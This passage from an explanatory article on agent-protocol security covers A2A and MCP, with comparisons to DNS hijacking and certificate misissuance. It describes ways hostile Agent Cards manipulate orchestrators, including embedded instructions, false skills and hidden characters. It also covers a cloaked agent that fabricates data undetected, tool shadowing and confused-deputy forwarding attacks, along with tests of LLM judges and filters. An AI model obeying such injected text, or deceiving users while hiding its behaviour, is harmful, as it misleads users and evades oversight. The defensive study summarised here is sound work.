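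- **To influence the choice of agent**, an author can include direct instructions to the orchestrator, exaggerated claims, or messages aimed at whatever software checks the card.
- **To misrepresent what the agent does**, an author can list false skills, skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, or skills that look harmless separately but not together.
- **To avoid detection**, an author can use look-alike characters, bury the important part in padding, disguise an address or leave out information.

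According to the researchers, eight of the ten also apply directly to MCP.

An author can also write a card with none of these features and run a different kind of agent behind it. Li and colleagues call this capability cloaking. They built small systems for travel, healthcare and finance, each with a host and three remote agents, and ran all the agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put one agent with a harmless card and hidden behavior into an otherwise honest system and gave it ordinary tasks.

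The systems never detected the cloaked agent, and the quality of their work fell:

| Field | Score without the cloaked agent | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 |

This result is more striking given the cloaked agent's published instructions, which were to invent all its data, multiply every number by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and begin with a banner announcing that everything was fabricated. If the agent followed them, the deception should have been very easy to spot. The result comes from one model released in 2025, and a newer one might well notice the banner, but a real attacker wouldn't include it.

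A company can also change how its agent behaves without touching the card, as the developer of postmark-mcp did with his server.

### Can a model screen the cards?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker called SECCARD that examines a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. It first confirms that the required fields are present. It then uses fixed rules to look for warning signs such as invisible characters, superlatives, very long descriptions and skills that don't match the agent's stated purpose. It adds up points from these rules and rates the card benign, suspicious or malicious. Separately, a language model judge gives its own rating. This judge has no tools and no memory, so a card that misleads it can do no more than distort its rating.

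The researchers tested nine models as judges on three collections. One was the 310 real cards. For the second, they chose 60 benign cards from that collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for every type of manipulation. The third contained 260 cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written, all of them hostile in some way. "Caught" in this table is the share of bad cards the judge detected, and "false alarms" is the share of benign cards it flagged:

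| Judge | Real cards: caught | Real cards: false alarms | Altered cards: caught | Unaltered originals: false alarms | Synthetic cards: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
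| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The study's headline result is GPT-5.5's 97.0 percent with 1.7 percent false alarms. That false-alarm rate represents one card out of 60 and is probably too low. The 60 originals came from the same benign cards as the second column of numbers, yet all nine judges raised fewer false alarms on them. If the 60 were typical, Claude Opus 4.8 should have flagged about 15, but it flagged 3. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe the sample as random, but those 60 cards seem to have been easier than the rest, so 5.0 percent is a better guide to how often GPT-5.5 would flag honest cards in practice.

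The detection rates for the two artificial collections count a malicious card as caught only if the judge used the word "malicious". A host that also held back suspicious cards would catch at least as many malicious cards, and perhaps more.

#### What this means for automatic admission

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, an orchestrator would have held back 39 of the 310 real cards. The reviewers distrusted 25 of these and found the other 14 benign. The orchestrator would also have let through 3 cards that the reviewers distrusted. This filter is useful if a person then checks the 39 cards. If the orchestrator refuses them automatically, it shuts out 14 operators with benign cards, most of whom would never learn why.

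The balance gets worse if hostile cards are rarer than suspicious ones, as they were in this collection. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cards are hostile. A judge that catches 89.3 percent of hostile cards and wrongly flags 5.0 percent of honest ones would stop about 9 hostile cards and 50 honest ones. With the headline figures, it would stop about 10 hostile cards and 17 honest ones.

The best judge also depends on the decision the orchestrator has to make. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first on the real cards because its verdicts matched the reviewers' three labels most closely. When the only choice was whether to trust a card or hold it back, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 7 mistakes and GPT-5.5 made 17. But Flash Lite missed nearly a third of the altered cards, so it may have done well on the real ones mainly because most of them are harmless.

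Judges also varied widely on particular tricks. Ranking manipulation, the type on Einstein's card, is the one with a confirmed example on the public web. In the altered cards, GPT-5.5 caught all 60 cases of it, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75 percent, and Phi-4, a small model that users can run on their own computers, caught 17 percent. A developer who switches to a cheaper judge could lose most of the protection against one trick while other results barely change.

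None of these tests shows what would have happened without the checker. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether a judge recognized hostile text, not whether an orchestrator would have obeyed it. They did not test attackers who adjust their cards over time, which they leave to future work. I would use a judge like this to decide which cards a person should read, but I wouldn't rely on it alone before giving an unknown agent Nora's payment details.

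### Who is speaking now?

Even when Nora's host has found the real hotel agent and the agent's card is accurate, text from someone else can still appear in the conversation under the wrong name.

An A2A message has a field for the sender's role, with two ordinary values, user and agent. When Nora's orchestrator writes to the hotel's agent, it takes the user role, even though it is a program and Nora may not have seen the message. The role shows which direction the message is going, not who wrote it. The protocol handles identity at the connection level, where the hotel's agent can check which account signed in, if it requires sign-in.

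Checking identity works fairly well between two parties. Suppose a stranger contacts a hotel's agent, gives the name of a guest, Nora, and asks it to send her booking details to a new address. The hotel can ignore the name and check which account sent the request. But if its model judges identity from the conversation alone, anyone who types Nora's name could pass for her.

#### Task numbers and updates

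Some of the protection depends on small decisions by developers, such as how a server handles task IDs. Ghumare warns that knowing a task's ID shouldn't be enough to read the task, so the server should check that the caller has a right to it. The server should also give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and for one the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise, strangers could find out which IDs are real by trying them.

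The hotel's agent can also send updates to Nora's host. If the booking takes a while, the host can give the agent a web address where it can report progress. Others might send messages to that address too, such as a false notice that the booking is complete. The host therefore gives the agent a secret token to include with each update, and the host should use a different token for each such arrangement. Ghumare adds that the host must check that it created the task in question. It should also expect to receive the same update more than once, since A2A permits repeat deliveries.

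#### Messages through a middleman

Attribution gets harder when there are three or more parties. The hotel's agent might pass the payment to another company's agent, which then needs Nora's approval. A2A has a task state that the payment agent can use to report that it needs authorization. The hotel's agent passes the request back to Nora's orchestrator, which asks Nora. If her answer returns along the same route as ordinary text, the payment agent receives only the hotel agent's report of an approval. It can't tell whether Nora gave it, or what exactly she agreed to.

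The specification has some safeguards. As Ghumare explains, an agent must not treat the "authorization required" state as permission for anything, and a credential from one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. Credentials should also be sent through a separate channel to the agent that asked for them, because every agent in the chain can read anything sent with the messages. A credential that records who delegated what to whom would address the problem more directly.

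Two of the attacks in A2ASecBench exploit the host's role as a middleman between the user and a remote agent. In one, a user asks the host to have a remote agent open an address inside that agent's private network. The host forwards the request, and the remote agent carries it out with its own access rights. In the other, a hostile remote agent hides a script in a document, and the host delivers it to the user. Li and colleagues describe the host as a confused deputy. Both attacks succeeded in every test, but they counted the second as a success when the document reached the user's side, without checking whether the script would run in a browser.

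They then put NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter for language-model applications, between the user and the host:

| Attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The host forwards a user's request for a private address | 100% | 23% to 48% |
| The host delivers a remote agent's script | 100% | 91% to 94% |

The filter did better on the first attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to the recognizable pattern of a private address. They recommend that hosts inspect what they forward, to protect the agents and people on the other side as well as themselves. The remote agent dealt only with the host, so the tests don't show whether it would have refused if it had known the request came from a stranger.

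#### Signing every message

An agent could sign each message so that a recipient can check who wrote it, even after other parties have passed it on. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares protocols that handle signing differently. It reports tests of ACP and CORAL, two alternatives to A2A, but assesses A2A itself only from published research.

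ACP makes signatures on message parts optional. When the researchers ran it without strict settings, they could tamper with messages and extract data. ACP's developers merged it into A2A in August 2025, so the result is partly historical, but it is still a reason for caution with any protocol that lets developers decide whether to use signatures.

CORAL's design is stronger. It checks messages as they pass between agents, keeps sessions apart and ties each agent's identity to a decentralized identifier, a name that its holder controls with a cryptographic key. But Louck and colleagues found authentication and authorization failures at the gateway that clients use to connect to the public version.

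They recommend combining CORAL's overall design with mandatory integrity checks on every message. Nora's orchestrator could then reject a message that someone had altered on the way or falsely attributed to the hotel's agent. The payment agent could also check an approval signed by Nora's orchestrator, even if it arrived through the hotel's agent. The signature would identify the orchestrator that sent the approval, but the payment agent would still have to rely on that orchestrator's claim that Nora had given it.

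## What does DNS hijacking teach about names that resolve to the wrong party?

Nora's host finds remote servers and agents by their web addresses. It fetches the hotel's Agent Card from the hotel's domain and sends her mail requests to her email company's domain. Both steps depend on the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a name like `mail.example.com` into the numerical address of a computer. The MCP Registry's domain check also relies on DNS, so it is only as reliable as a company's control over its own DNS records.

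DNS is also a useful comparison because attackers have been falsifying its answers for decades, leaving a long record of which repairs worked. Its administrators have also had to deal with identical names that people chose independently, which is the problem Nora's host has with two tools called `send_email`.

### From a name to an address

Suppose the email company runs its server at `mail.example.com`. If nobody has looked up the name recently, the lookup takes five steps:

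1. **Nora's computer asks a resolver.** This is a server that looks up names for many users, often at their internet provider.
2. **The resolver asks a root server.** The root servers list only who runs each top-level domain, the last part of a name. They refer the resolver to the servers for `.com`.
3. **The resolver asks the registry's servers.** A registry keeps the list of names under one top-level domain. For `.com` this is the company Verisign, whose servers refer the resolver to the name servers for `example.com`.
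4. **The resolver asks the authoritative server.** This server holds the domain's own records, and it replies with the numerical address.
5. **The resolver passes the address to Nora's computer and keeps a copy.** Each record has a time limit, after which the resolver has to ask again.

The email company doesn't edit the registry's list itself. It logs in to a registrar, a business that sells domain names and sends its customers' changes to the registry. Each of these parties can be the source of a wrong answer:

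| Where the false answer enters | What the attacker does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The resolver's stored copies | Sends a forged reply | Kaminsky's finding, 2008 |
| The registrar | Changes a customer's records | Twelve cryptocurrency sites, 2026 |
| The company running the name servers | Changes records from inside its network | Netnod, in the Sea Turtle campaign |
| The top-level domain | Takes control of a whole country's ending | `.gh`, `.sl` and `.as`, 2026 |
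| The root | Changes the list of top-level domains | None known in 2019 |

The last row comes from Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues at Cisco Talos, a security research group that investigated Sea Turtle. They knew of no campaign that had compromised the root servers.

### Why a 16-bit identifier was too small

A resolver puts a number, the transaction ID, on each question and accepts a reply only if it carries the same number. An attacker who can't see the question can still attempt cache poisoning by sending forged replies and hoping that one has the right number and arrives before the real reply. If one does, the resolver stores the false address and gives it to everyone who asks until the address expires.

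The 16-bit transaction ID has 65,536 possible values. According to CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), an attacker needs 32,768 attempts on average to guess a properly random ID. Some resolvers made guessing easier by choosing predictable IDs. Others sent several identical queries at once, which gave each forged reply more than one chance to match.

For years, the main protection was that the resolver stored the genuine answer after a failed attempt, so the attacker had to wait for it to expire before trying again. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to try again immediately, so 32,768 attempts no longer took long. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, alerted software makers that spring and published its warning on 8 July.

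The makers' patches gave attackers a second number to guess, the port. A resolver sends each question from a numbered port, and the reply has to come back to the same port. Many resolvers had used one port for every question. Choosing a random port each time adds about 16 bits, which raises the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion and the average number of attempts to about 2 billion. The real figures are somewhat lower because some ports are reserved or already in use.

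CERT/CC considered attacks on a patched resolver impractical but not impossible. It also warned that some routers and firewalls can undo the patch by rewriting port numbers as traffic leaves a network. Cursor's routing fault similarly undid the protection its server prefixes provided.

### Changing the record itself

Random ports don't help if the attacker changes the genuine DNS record, because the correct server then gives the false answer. The Sea Turtle campaign worked this way. Adamitis and colleagues traced it from January 2017 to early 2019 and found at least 40 compromised organizations in 13 countries. They attributed it with high confidence to a state-sponsored group.

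The group's targets were mostly foreign ministries, military and intelligence agencies, and energy companies in the Middle East and North Africa. To reach them, it first broke into businesses the targets relied on, including registrars, telecommunications companies and internet providers. It could then direct a target's domain to its own name servers for a few minutes to a few days.

Users who looked up the domain during that time reached the attackers' copy of a login page. The copy recorded their passwords and passed them on to the real service, so users noticed only a brief delay. The browser's padlock still appeared because the attackers had obtained valid certificates for the hijacked names. In some cases, the attackers set the time limit on the false record to one second, probably so that few resolvers would still have it cached afterward.

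One victim was Netnod, a Swedish non-profit that runs name servers for others. By changing records there, the attackers collected the passwords of people who administer domains under `.sa`, Saudi Arabia's top-level domain. The group continued its attacks after they became public. *Sea Turtle keeps on swimming*, a follow-up by Adamitis that July, described new infrastructure and a new hijacking technique that he linked to the group with moderate confidence.

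Adamitis and colleagues recommend a registry lock, which blocks changes to a domain's records until the owner confirms them through a separate channel. This is the same idea as asking Nora again when a tool definition changes, but a company rarely changes its name servers, so it will probably read the request.

The 2026 cases show that these weak points remain. In October, Google disclosed that attackers had hijacked the top-level domains of Ghana (`.gh`), Sierra Leone (`.sl`) and American Samoa (`.as`) and obtained certificates for several Google domains (Arghire, 2026, *Google Domains Impacted by Recent ccTLD Hijacks*). *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services* (Arntz, 2026) reports that other services were affected too. An attacker who controls `.gh` can decide where any name ending in `.gh` leads, however well Google protects its own computers.

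The same month, attackers redirected visitors from 12 cryptocurrency websites to pages that emptied the visitors' digital wallets. The sites' operators reported registrar-level break-ins involving domain services associated with Vercel Domains and Name.com, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated*.

An agent might be an easier victim than the people in these cases. A host that has stored Nora's login for her mail server typically sends it on every connection, and nobody is there to notice that a page loaded slightly slower than usual.

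### What DNSSEC proves

DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS records. The email company signs the records for `example.com`. The `.com` registry publishes and signs a hash of the company's public key, and the root does the same for `.com`. A resolver that already has the root's public key can check each step from the root down. ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), a notice from the maintainers of the DNS program BIND, called DNSSEC "the only full solution" to cache poisoning, since a forger who guesses both numbers still can't produce the signature.

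A valid signature shows that the answer came from whoever holds the domain's key and that nobody altered it on the way. It leaves several things open:

- **Control of the registration.** An attacker with the registrar's access can often replace or remove the hash that the registry publishes, and the chain then vouches for the attacker's key or for nothing.
- **The last stretch.** The resolver usually does the checking. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that very few users' devices check signatures themselves, so most have to take the resolver's word.
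- **The owner's honesty.** A squatter can sign the records of a look-alike domain as correctly as anyone else.

After about 20 years, most domains still have no DNSSEC signatures. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36 percent and secure delegation at 7 percent for 2025. According to CircleID, validation is the share of users' queries that go through a resolver that checks signatures, and secure delegation is the share of domains with signed records. A lookup is protected only if the resolver checks signatures and the domain is signed. If the two were independent and every domain received equal traffic, about 2.5 percent of lookups would be protected. The true share is probably different, because some countries do well on both measures and popular domains get far more traffic than others.

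Part of the reason is that signing is easy to get wrong. In many places, a domain's owner still has to copy key information by hand from one company's website to another's, and do it again whenever the key changes. A mistake makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, a risk that unsigned domains don't have. Resolver operators face a similar risk. ICANN scheduled a change of the root key for 11 October 2026 and warned that a checking resolver without the new key would stop resolving names altogether.

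Incentives and automation have helped DNSSEC spread. According to CircleID (2023), about 60 percent of names under the Dutch `.nl` had DNSSEC by 2023, apparently partly because of financial rewards, while `.com` had some 7 million signed names. That is a small share of the 159.4 million names now under `.com`. Several country registries accept key changes automatically, but `.com` and other generic top-level domains need ICANN's approval before they can do the same. Engineers have since published common guidelines, which could make that approval easier.

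Signed Agent Cards and signed tool definitions are at an earlier stage of the same adoption process as DNSSEC. They are optional, a signing mistake can cut off an honest operator, and signing brings little benefit until hosts check signatures. DNSSEC's history suggests that most operators won't adopt them just because the design is good.

### When a private name becomes public

In DNS, two parties can also have a legitimate claim to the same name, which was not the case in any of the attacks so far. This problem is the closest parallel to a merged tool list.

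Many companies have used invented endings such as `.corp` for computers on their internal networks. This works because the company's own resolver answers for those names. But if an employee opens a laptop in a café, the laptop may look up the same names through a public resolver. As long as `.corp` doesn't exist on the public internet, the lookup fails. If someone ran `.corp` publicly, the laptop could connect to a stranger's computer. ICANN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) compares this to calling for "Mary" in an office that has only one Mary, then calling for her in a shopping mall and expecting the same person to answer.

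The question became urgent in 2012, when ICANN took applications for new top-level domains. Of roughly 1,400 proposed endings, it judged only `.corp`, `.home` and `.mail` to be high-risk. The three account for more than 100 million queries a day at the root, though none of them exists, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name business. ICANN put the more than 20 applications for these endings on hold and rejected them all in 2018. Domain Incite's *New gTLD application fee rises by thousands after collision call* reports that a study group later recommended a new risk assessment for the three endings, but ICANN's board refused.

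For other new endings, ICANN introduced controlled interruption in 2014. For the first 90 days, the registry answers stray queries with the address 127.0.53.53. Addresses beginning with 127 always refer to the computer asking, so the connection fails and no data leaves the machine. The "53" is the port number DNS uses. An administrator who finds the address in a log and searches for it will probably reach ICANN's explanation. ICANN had considered a honeypot, a server that would receive the stray traffic and alert its senders, but preferred interruption partly because it protects privacy better.

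The results look good but are somewhat uncertain. ICANN's *Name Collision Analysis Project Study Two Report* (2024) describes an earlier review that found few reported problems, only one of them between 2017 and 2019. Some members of the study group objected that people may not report the problems they have, and nobody had defined success in advance. The interruption itself has also broken working systems, with mild to severe effects.

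The method also has a growing gap because its special address exists only in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. When ICANN designed the method, fewer than 5 percent of internet hosts supported the newer system, IPv6. Now more than 40 percent do. ICANN's *Name Collision IPv6 Research Study* (2026) proposed an equivalent IPv6 address, but engineers objected that only the internet's standards body could assign one. ICANN therefore decided to use only IPv4 in the 2026 round of new domain endings.

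ICANN has added an earlier test for that round. According to a draft of the rules, ICANN's *Name Collision* (2025), ICANN will first look for signs of private use in existing traffic. Endings that pass will go live temporarily on name servers that ICANN manages, so that it can measure stray queries before anyone else receives them. If it finds a high risk, it will remove the ending.

### The package with the higher version number

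Programmers have had a version of this problem with packages. A company often keeps its own packages in a private store and gets everything else from public ones such as npm. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that when a name exists in both, it can resolve to the wrong package.

Birsan found the names of internal packages in files that companies had published by accident. Pixel Envy's *Dependency Confusion Can Allow Malicious Packages to Insert Themselves Into Builds* quotes him naming Apple, Yelp and Tesla among these companies. He then published packages with the same names in public repositories, and the companies' systems downloaded and ran his code. Willison (2021) notes that the companies paid him more than $130,000 for reporting the flaw.

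The cause was the rule for choosing between two packages with the same name. Willison gives the example of pip, the standard installer for Python packages. One of its options adds a second store to search, and pip then installs the highest version it finds in either store. If a company used version 1.4 of its own package and a stranger published version 2.0 under the same name, pip would install the stranger's. The company could add a store to the search but couldn't set pip to prefer its own.

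This rule is dangerous because the publisher chooses the version number, so anyone can win the comparison by picking a larger one. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* describes a fix that removes the comparison by configuring pip with a single store instead of adding a second.

### How close is the comparison?

| In DNS or package stores | With tool servers | Where they differ |
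|---|---|---|
| A private and a public name are identical | Two servers offer `send_email` | ICANN can refuse a top-level domain, but nobody approves tool names |
| An installer finds the same name in two stores | A host finds the same name in two tool lists | The installer follows one documented rule, while hosts follow different ones |
| A record points to an address its owner has given up | A directory links to an abandoned repository | The domain's owner can delete the record, but only the directory can correct its link |
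| An attacker gets into a registrar account | An attacker uses a developer's leaked GitHub token | Very little |
| An attacker forges a reply | A hostile server describes its own tools | The hostile server needs no forgery, since the host asks it for text |
| DNSSEC signs records | Operators sign cards or tool definitions | DNSSEC has one root key, while MCP and A2A have no equivalent |

A merged tool list resembles a resolver with no agreed order of precedence. In ordinary DNS, every public lookup starts from the same root, so `mail.example.com` has one owner wherever Nora is. Her tool list has no shared root, so the host she uses determines which server receives a `send_email` call.

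Birsan's case also suggests that "first listed wins" is a safer rule for hosts than letting the model choose by description. The order depends on the user's settings, which a server's developer can't normally change. The competing developers write the descriptions themselves, much as package developers set the version numbers that pip relied on.

The third row of the table describes a dangling record. A company might rent a server, point a name at it, cancel the rental and forget the record. The next customer to rent that address then receives visitors who use that name. Hosting companies do reassign addresses, and Adamitis and colleagues warn that they have since resold many of Sea Turtle's old ones to harmless customers. The abandoned server listings that Li and Gao found are open to takeover for the same reason. They may be harder to clean up because their developers have left, whereas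 a company that still uses its domain has a reason to check its records.

A host could borrow controlled interruption. If a newly connected server offered a tool name already in use, the host could make calls to the new tool fail for a while, with a message explaining the conflict, and leave the old tool working. If the host blocked both tools, the weather developer could disable Nora's mail whenever he liked by adding a tool called `send_email`, which costs nothing. ICANN's method does interrupt the existing users of a name, but that is tolerable partly because an applicant for a top-level domain paid $185,000 in 2012, so few people would apply just to cause trouble.

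### A resolver follows fixed rules

The comparison with DNS fails when the model chooses a tool. A DNS resolver matches names exactly, so the same query against the same records returns the same answer, and an administrator can trace a wrong answer to the server that supplied it. A model chooses a tool by meaning, so the same request can lead to a different choice on another day, and the administrator has no faulty record to find.

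Modern resolvers also accept records from a server only for names under the domain it is responsible for. If the server for `weather.example` adds an address for `mail.example.com`, the resolver ignores it. Tool shadowing succeeds because the shared context has no such limit.

The resolver's rule would be hard to apply to a model's tools. Every DNS record has a field for the name it concerns, so a program can check whether the server that sent it had authority over that name. A tool description is prose with no such field, so the host would have to understand each sentence to know whose tool it was about.

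A model's ability to understand text gives it some defense that a DNS resolver lacks, since it may recognize a poisoned description and refuse it. But models don't always act on what they recognize, whereas a resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures rejects a forged record every time, whatever text it contains.

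## What do wrongly issued certificates teach about trusted issuers?

A false DNS answer can send Nora's host to an attacker's computer, but that computer shouldn't be able to produce a valid certificate for `mail.example.com`. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a public key belongs to a name. The host accepts the statement because it trusts the CA.

A CA sometimes certifies a key for someone who has no right to the name, which is called misissuance. CAs and browser makers have been working on this problem since at least 2011, and the design of one naming system for agents draws heavily on their fixes.

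### How a CA certifies a name

Many CAs use an automated procedure called ACME. The email company would get its certificate like this:

1. **The company applies.** It creates a pair of keys and sends the CA the public key and the name `mail.example.com`.
2. **The CA sets a test.** It sends back a random code for the company to publish in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website.
3. **The CA looks for the code.** If the code is there, the CA concludes that the applicant controls the domain.
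4. **The CA signs the certificate.** It contains the name, the public key and an expiry date.
5. **Nora's host checks it.** When the host connects, the server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The host then checks the CA's signature against its root store, the list of CAs it trusts.

Someone who has hijacked the domain's DNS can pass the test in step 3, as several of the attackers described earlier did. Step 5 has a more basic weakness, because a host accepts, with few exceptions, a certificate for any name from any CA in its root store. Even if the email company chooses its own CA carefully, a CA it has never heard of can still issue a stranger a certificate for `mail.example.com`. DNS is stricter, since the registry for `.nl` has no control over names under `.com`.

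### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation by the security company Fox-IT, describes how an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network containing the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware device, and staff needed a smartcard to activate them. But while a key was active, the intruder could use a compromised server to have the device sign false certificates, without stealing the key.

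DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July, when it restored a routine test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates DigiNotar had issued with its office records, and they didn't match. Over the next eight days, DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, declaring them invalid before their expiry dates. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the incident.

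DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites, including Gmail. In August, attackers used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT thinks they most likely redirected the victims by poisoning DNS caches. The certificate then made the false site look genuine to most browsers.

A Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a Chrome browser warning on a Google support forum. Chrome did an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, a form of pinning, so it rejected a certificate that had passed the standard checks. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

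Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because a certificate missing from the logs could still have been issued. The intruder had compromised all eight CA servers, and DigiNotar generally stored its logs on those same servers, where Fox-IT found evidence of tampering.

The estimate of victims is based on requests that browsers sent to DigiNotar to check whether the Google certificate was still valid. These requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Fox-IT calls this a very rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share an address and one user can have several. DigiNotar's own servers received the requests during the attack, and on 28 July its staff noticed someone in Iran checking a false certificate.

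On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

### How Certificate Transparency works

The break-in prompted engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, as explained in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an account of a later misissuance. The idea is to put every certificate on public record, outside the control of the CA that issued it. A certificate usually passes through these steps:

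1. **The CA submits it.** Before issuing the final certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several transparency logs, which different organizations run.
2. **Each log returns a signed promise.** This is a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours. The CA normally includes these timestamps in the certificate.
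3. **The browser looks for the promises.** Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
4. **The log adds the entry to a Merkle tree.** This structure condenses the whole log into one hash, which the operator signs.
5. **Anyone can ask for an inclusion proof.** This short list of hashes shows that a particular certificate is in the log.
6. **Monitors read the new entries.** A monitor is a program that looks for certain names and alerts their owners.

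Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing leaves two, then one, called the root. Changing any certificate would change the root.

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of certificate 4, the combined hash of certificates 1 and 2, and the combined hash of certificates 5 to 8. The person checking computes the hash of certificate 3 and combines it with these three in the right order. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log.

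Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 30 |

For a billion entries, log₂ *n* is 29.9, which rounds up to 30. A proof of 30 hashes at 32 bytes each takes up 960 bytes.

A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version. An operator who deletes an entry can't produce a valid proof. But an operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

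Certificate Transparency detects misissuance but doesn't prevent it. A log's operator doesn't check whether the applicant owned the name, so a false certificate can be logged and work normally in a browser. If browsers had required logging in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate for browsers to accept it. Google could then have found it in July, but only if someone had been checking the logs.

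### Logged certificates that nobody noticed

The 2025 case shows that wrongly issued certificates can go unnoticed when nobody checks for them. Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, which needs a certificate covering that address to accept encrypted connections. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

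Fina told Cloudflare that it had made them for internal tests and entered the wrong address. The certificates named a fictional company, and most of the domains listed in them didn't exist, so Fina evidently hadn't checked who controlled the names. All 12 went into public logs. Cloudflare's timeline shows how long each one remained unrevoked:

| Time until Fina revoked it | Certificates |
|---|---|
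| 33 minutes or less | 5 |
| About three to six weeks | 4 |
| Until 4 September 2025, after the public reports | 3 |

The oldest of the last three certificates had been usable for more than three months. The first public report appeared on 1 September 2025, over 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the wrongly issued certificates, because it operates transparency logs and sells a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons for missing them. Its alert system didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It received too many alerts about its own names to review by hand and hadn't built good enough filters. It had also left alerts off for some of its domains because there were so many. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's vulnerability program, but staff misjudged both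 reports. The company finally responded to a message on a public mailing list.

To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1 and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

Who could have been harmed depended on which root store their software used. Microsoft's included Fina, while those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. A host on Windows that used the system's root store would therefore have trusted Fina, even if Nora browsed the web with Firefox and never visited a site that used Fina. About nine hours after Cloudflare notified Microsoft, Microsoft replied that it was blocking the certificates.

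Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Most DNS clients, unlike browsers, don't require certificates to be logged. An agent's host is often more like a DNS client, since common networking libraries don't require log timestamps by default. If a CA issued an unlogged certificate for Nora's mail server, her browser might reject it while her host accepted it.

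Cloudflare has since added a dashboard for tracking certificates, but a small company with one MCP server still has to arrange for somebody to watch for certificates issued for its name. Its size should make this easier, because it might expect only a handful of new certificates a year, so an unfamiliar one would stand out.

### Other repairs

CAs and browser makers agree on common rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. Three of these rules make misissuance harder or limit how long it matters:

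- **Checks from several places.** An attacker who can redirect internet traffic near a CA may fool a single check of a domain. Since September 2025, CAs have had to repeat the check from several network locations and refuse the application if too few agree.
- **Limits set by the owner.** A domain's owner can publish a DNS record, called a CAA record, that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. CAs have had to check for this record since 2017.
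- **Shorter lifetimes.** The maximum for a new website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029.

These rules would have done little in the two cases above:

| Repair | DigiNotar | Fina |
|---|---|---|
| Checks from several places | No effect, since the intruder bypassed the checks | No effect, since Fina didn't check properly |
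| Owner-set limits | No effect, since the intruder controlled the signing | No effect, since CAA records cover domain names and not numerical addresses |
| 47-day lifetime | The Google certificate could still have worked for most of August | The certificate from May would have expired in July |

The first two rules stop an honest CA from making a mistake. They can't constrain a CA that ignores them or has lost control of its servers, so browser makers need to be able to stop trusting it.

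Browser makers can also withdraw trust from a CA gradually. According to Cloudflare, concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards led Chrome and Mozilla to reject certificates that the CA issued after November 2024. Older certificates kept working, so websites had time to switch. Chrome used the log timestamps to decide which certificates were new, so Entrust couldn't avoid the cutoff by backdating them. Entrust arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to supply its customers.

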